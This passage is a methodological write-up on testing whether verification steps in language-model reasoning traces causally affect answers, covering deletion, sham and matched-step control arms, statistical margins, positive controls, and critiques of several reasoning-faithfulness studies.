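| Zhang and colleagues | Calculator results shifted by about 10% | Final accuracy | A tool that returns no evidence | Some agents noticed conflicting results |

### Five arms

A complete test runs five arms on the same traces, each containing one chosen verification step. The experimenter chooses a fixed point a few sentences after that step, lets the model write the rest from there, and counts how often the new answer differs from the original.

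| Arm | What the model continues from | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| Intact trace | All the text up to the resume point | Measures sampling noise (the null flip rate) |
| Fresh continuation | Only the text before the check | Avoids off-policy text, because the model fills the gap itself |
| Deletion of the check | The text up to the resume point, without the check | Measures the effect under test |
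| Deletion of a matched random step | The same text, without a comparable step | Measures the damage that any gap causes |
| Sham edit | The intact text, cut and restored by the editing software | Exposes effects of the procedure |

The deletion arm needs some text between the check and the resume point, because otherwise it is identical to the fresh continuation. The seats example has this problem. The recalculation in step 3 and the tool call in steps 4 and 5 do the same job, so the experimenter should delete them together. This leaves only "That agrees", which makes no sense without them. The experimenter then has to cut the trace before step 3 and redraw any new sentence that starts the check again.

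The random deletion is necessary because breaking up a trace can change the answer regardless of what the deleted text said. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B decide when to speak in a group conversation. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. With no reasoning at all, the model spoke at almost 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so disrupting the format was enough to make it speak more. Reruns alone don't reveal this sensitivity. In tests of tool calling, *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved scores more than rerunning the same prompt did.

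If the check is a tool call, the experimenter can keep the call and replace its output with a neutral message, though even a bland message may carry meaning. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) used "Call recorded.", noted that a model might treat this as mild approval, and repeated the test with meaningless identifiers padded to the length of the real output.

Sending every arm through the same software gives much of the protection of a sham edit. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, where they deleted the reasoning from earlier turns of tool-using sessions and kept the calls and results. The effect on the success rate ranged from a drop of 51.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.9, depending on the model, so a result for one model doesn't reliably predict the result for another. The study had no arm that deleted a similar amount of other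 text, so it can't separate the effect of losing reasoning from the effect of losing context in general.

### Choosing the matched step

The random step should match the check in position, length, numerical content and the model's confidence just before it.

Position matters because models tend to draw on nearby text. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the attention-blocking scores from *Thought Anchors* to predict which steps in a trace were logically connected. On competition problems solved by QwQ-32B, the scores did no better than a rule that picked the nearest steps. If the check is closer to the resume point than the random step is, distance alone could make it look more important.

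The random step should be as long as the verification step, so that deleting either leaves a gap of the same size. The two should also match in numerical content, which requires more than an equal number of digits because a model can copy a stated answer. If the verification step repeats the current answer, such as 284, the random step should also contain it, or the experimenter should remove it from both.

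Control steps must match the tested steps in starting confidence, because an answer probability already near 1 may barely move whatever the step does. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* examined 314 traces and selected 1,704 steps, which it calls confabulated, because the probability of the model's preferred answer hardly moved. That probability already averaged 0.851, and the preferred answer never changed during these steps. The paper takes this stability as evidence that the model was not really verifying anything, but random steps with the same starting probability would show how much stability to expect. In Mendi and Bent's task, the probability of the decision was close to 1 whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted, so a score based on probabilities could not detect any contribution from the reasoning.

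Researchers also need to treat checks of intermediate results (local checks) separately from checks of the final answer, because averaging the two could hide that one kind is useful. Lee and colleagues counted 19.1 local checks and 6.1 final-answer checks per trace. When a local check led to an explicit correction, a judge model rated 84% of the corrected steps as valid, compared with 64% of the original steps.

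Some traces will have no suitable match. The experimenter should exclude them from every arm before running any edits, since excluding them later could bias the comparison.

### A worked example

Suppose the experimenter runs each arm on 200 problems. The answer flips in 24 problems (12%) with the intact trace, in 34 (17%) after deleting a random step, and in 38 (19%) after deleting the check. The sham edit also gives 12%, so the software is not causing the extra flips.

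The 19% alone suggests that the check decides almost one answer in five. But 12 of those points occur without any edit, and another 5 occur when the experimenter deletes any comparable step. That leaves a contrast of 2 points, with a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81/200 + 0.17 × 0.83/200) ≈ 0.075

The interval runs from −5.5 to +9.5 points, so the check may do nothing, or deleting it may change nine more answers in every hundred than deleting another step would. This result supports neither "no effect" nor "19%" as a conclusion. Reliably detecting a true difference of 2 points would take about 5,800 problems per arm.

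Pairing the arms by problem narrows the interval. Suppose 24 problems flip in both deletion arms, 14 flip only when the check is deleted, and 10 flip only when the random step is deleted. The contrast is still 2 points, but the margin of error falls to about 4.8 points.

### Right and wrong first answers

Deleting a good check should have little effect when the first answer is right, but should leave more errors uncorrected when the first answer is wrong. Combining these two groups of traces hides the second effect, because most first answers are right.

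Suppose the first answer is right in 160 of the 200 traces and wrong in 40. With the check, 97% of the first group and 30% of the second end correctly, compared with 98% and 10% without it. The check raises overall accuracy by only 3.2 points, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the pooled result is inconclusive. The result is clearer among the 40 traces with a wrong first answer, where the effect is concentrated and the check raises accuracy by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points.

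Ye and colleagues describe keeping only samples with correct final answers as standard practice. In traces that include a check, this filter keeps the wrong first answers that the check corrected and discards the ones it missed, which makes checks look more reliable than they are. Sorting traces by whether the check found an error causes a similar problem, because finding errors is part of what the experiment is meant to measure. The experimenter should instead sort traces by the first answer, which is given before the check begins.

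Verification steps rarely lead to corrections in ordinary traces. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an expert labelled 1,000 reflective steps. Of these, 482 rechecked an earlier result, and only 54 of those (11%) led to a correction. An experimenter who samples traces at random will mostly test checks that had nothing to correct, so it makes sense to collect extra traces with wrong first answers.

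### Cases with a known answer

A finding of no effect is informative only if the same procedure detects an effect where one certainly exists. Such a case is a positive control. Zaman and Srivastava formalise the idea as causal diagnosticity, which is the probability that a metric gives the higher score to the explanation known to be more faithful:

D = Pr(score of u > score of v | u is more faithful than v)

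Their results favour measuring the change in probability over checking whether the answer flipped. On fact-checking questions with Qwen2.5-7B, early answering had a diagnosticity of 0.030 when scored by whether the answer changed and 0.752 when scored by the change in probability. For adding mistakes, the figures were 0.074 and 0.493. The yes-or-no versions scored so low mostly because they tied the two explanations, and ties count as failures.

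A positive control can fail. After giving models false facts, Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the models assigned lower perplexity to the explanation that matched those facts than to the other one. On analogy questions, the models did so less than half the time.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) offers a good model for a full set of controls. Qwen3-4B followed chains of invented facts and wrote down each intermediate result. For every step, the researchers prepared a second prompt in which that step had a different result, so they knew which final answer should follow. They then used activation patching to copy the step's internal activations from the second run into the first without changing the visible text. They counted a success only if the model gave the predicted answer.

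| Intervention | Model gives the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patch the stated step | 76.9% |
| Patch a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch the original fact in the prompt (positive control) | 83% |
| Patch after the answer | 0% |
| Edit the step's text instead | 88.2% |

Requiring a particular answer removes most of the noise, because a random change is unlikely to produce that answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates the model's dependence on its steps by 11.4 points on matched items. But text editing scored higher than the positive control, so part of the gap may come from patches that didn't fully take effect.

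An experimenter can build a positive control for a verification step by putting information in the check that appears nowhere else. In the seats example, the check could be a tool call that reads a maintenance log and reports 26 broken seats instead of 38. The answer should then be 296, and deleting the tool's output should change it back to 284 almost every time. If the test doesn't detect this effect, its null results on ordinary checks are weak evidence that those checks have no effect.

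Cases where the model doesn't need its reasoning are also useful as negative controls. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write out full derivations for questions that already stated the answer. The model could still copy the answer from the derivation instead of from the question, so this control is less certain than it seems.

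### Eliciting richer reflection

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* includes an experiment on 62 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong first answer. The researchers cut each trace after that answer, then used instructions and worked examples to make the model explain the cause of its error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 cases (69%, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 79%).

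The only baseline is the original failures, so regression to the mean probably accounts for some of the corrections. The paper reports no control that continues from the same cut without added instructions, which would measure this effect, and no control with a simple instruction to check again. If plain continuation had corrected 20 of the 62 failures, the instructions would have added 37 percentage points instead of 69.

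Fresh reasoning may also matter more than the instruction to reflect. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) gave Qwen3-14B a trace that conflicted with the evidence. The model followed the trace in 73.6% of conflicts when told to check it and in 72.2% without that instruction. When the model reasoned afresh and was shown the old trace only as notes that might be wrong, it followed the evidence in 86.6% of conflicts. An arm that restarts the reasoning without mentioning causes or strategies would show whether the richer reflection adds anything.

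The experiment also left out traces whose first answer was right. A prompt that asks why an answer failed implies that the answer is wrong, so a model might abandon a right one. DeepSeek-R1 alone solved 1,773 of the paper's MATH and AIME problems. If the prompt made it get 2.5% of those wrong, the loss of about 44 right answers would cancel out the 43 corrections.

The result is good evidence that the models could still solve many of these problems after a failed check, but weak evidence that the specific kinds of reflection were responsible. The paper says it does not isolate their separate contributions.

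### Suppressing checks

Long and colleagues tried to save computation by stopping unnecessary checks. A small classifier detects when a model is about to recheck a result, and the system looks up the 30 most similar of about 10,000 past checks. If more than 80% of those 30 were unnecessary, the system inserts a sentence saying that the result needs no further checking and that the model will proceed.

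The researchers compared this selective method with unedited runs and with runs that suppressed every detected check. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Unedited | All checks suppressed | Selective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% |

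Suppressing every check lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and problem set, so the small loss is unlikely to be chance. The missing checks may not be the only cause, because the inserted sentence also states that the model's result is correct and interrupts the text. A neutral sentence in the same place would separate the effect of the interruption from that of the missing check. The wording matters too, because a weaker message, "No need to check", sometimes made the model check repeatedly.

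Selective suppression did better than full suppression for all three models. Long and colleagues credit this to choosing the right checks, but the selective method also interrupts the model less often. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen checks would test whether the choice matters.

The accuracy gains over unedited runs are too small to interpret. For Qwen3-8B, the gain was 0.48 points, or 11 of 2,294 answers, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. On MATH500, with one run per problem, the gain was 7 answers out of 500. The reduction in length is better supported and averages 8% to 9% per model. The paper's headline reduction of up to 20.3% comes from suppressing every check, while the selective method reduced length by 16.8% on the same problems.

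The two studies had the following controls:

| Control | Richer reflection | Suppressed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Intact runs | Only the original failures | Separate unedited runs |
| Fresh continuation from the same point | None reported | None reported |
| Matched edit | None reported | Full suppression only, which differs in number of edits |
| Sham edit | None reported | None reported |
| Right and wrong first answers | Wrong only | Combined |
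| Positive control | None reported | None reported |

### When runs are scarce

With 200 problems, five arms and ten continuations per arm, the full design takes 10,000 continuations, or 20 million tokens at 2,000 tokens each. Agents that write software use far more tokens per run, and small effects quickly become impractical to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues of a 500-task coding benchmark, in which detecting a 2-point gain took about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain took about 36.

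The sham edit is the first arm to reduce, because a pilot on a few dozen traces and a comparison of the raw requests will catch most gross software faults. If the pilot finds none, the sham and intact runs can serve as a single null arm. The fresh continuation can be dropped next if the question is only whether this particular check matters, not whether the model would have replaced it.

The experiment should keep the arm that deletes a matched random step, even if the null arm has to be cut. In the worked example, dividing 1,000 runs equally among the five arms gives the main contrast a margin of error of 7.5 points. Running each deletion arm on 400 problems and leaving 200 runs for the other arms reduces the margin to about 5.3 points.

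The experimenter can also save runs by excluding traces whose answer was almost certain before the check, as long as separate continuations establish this in advance. The result then applies only to traces whose answer was still unsettled before the check. If the budget covers only one group, traces with wrong first answers are the better choice.
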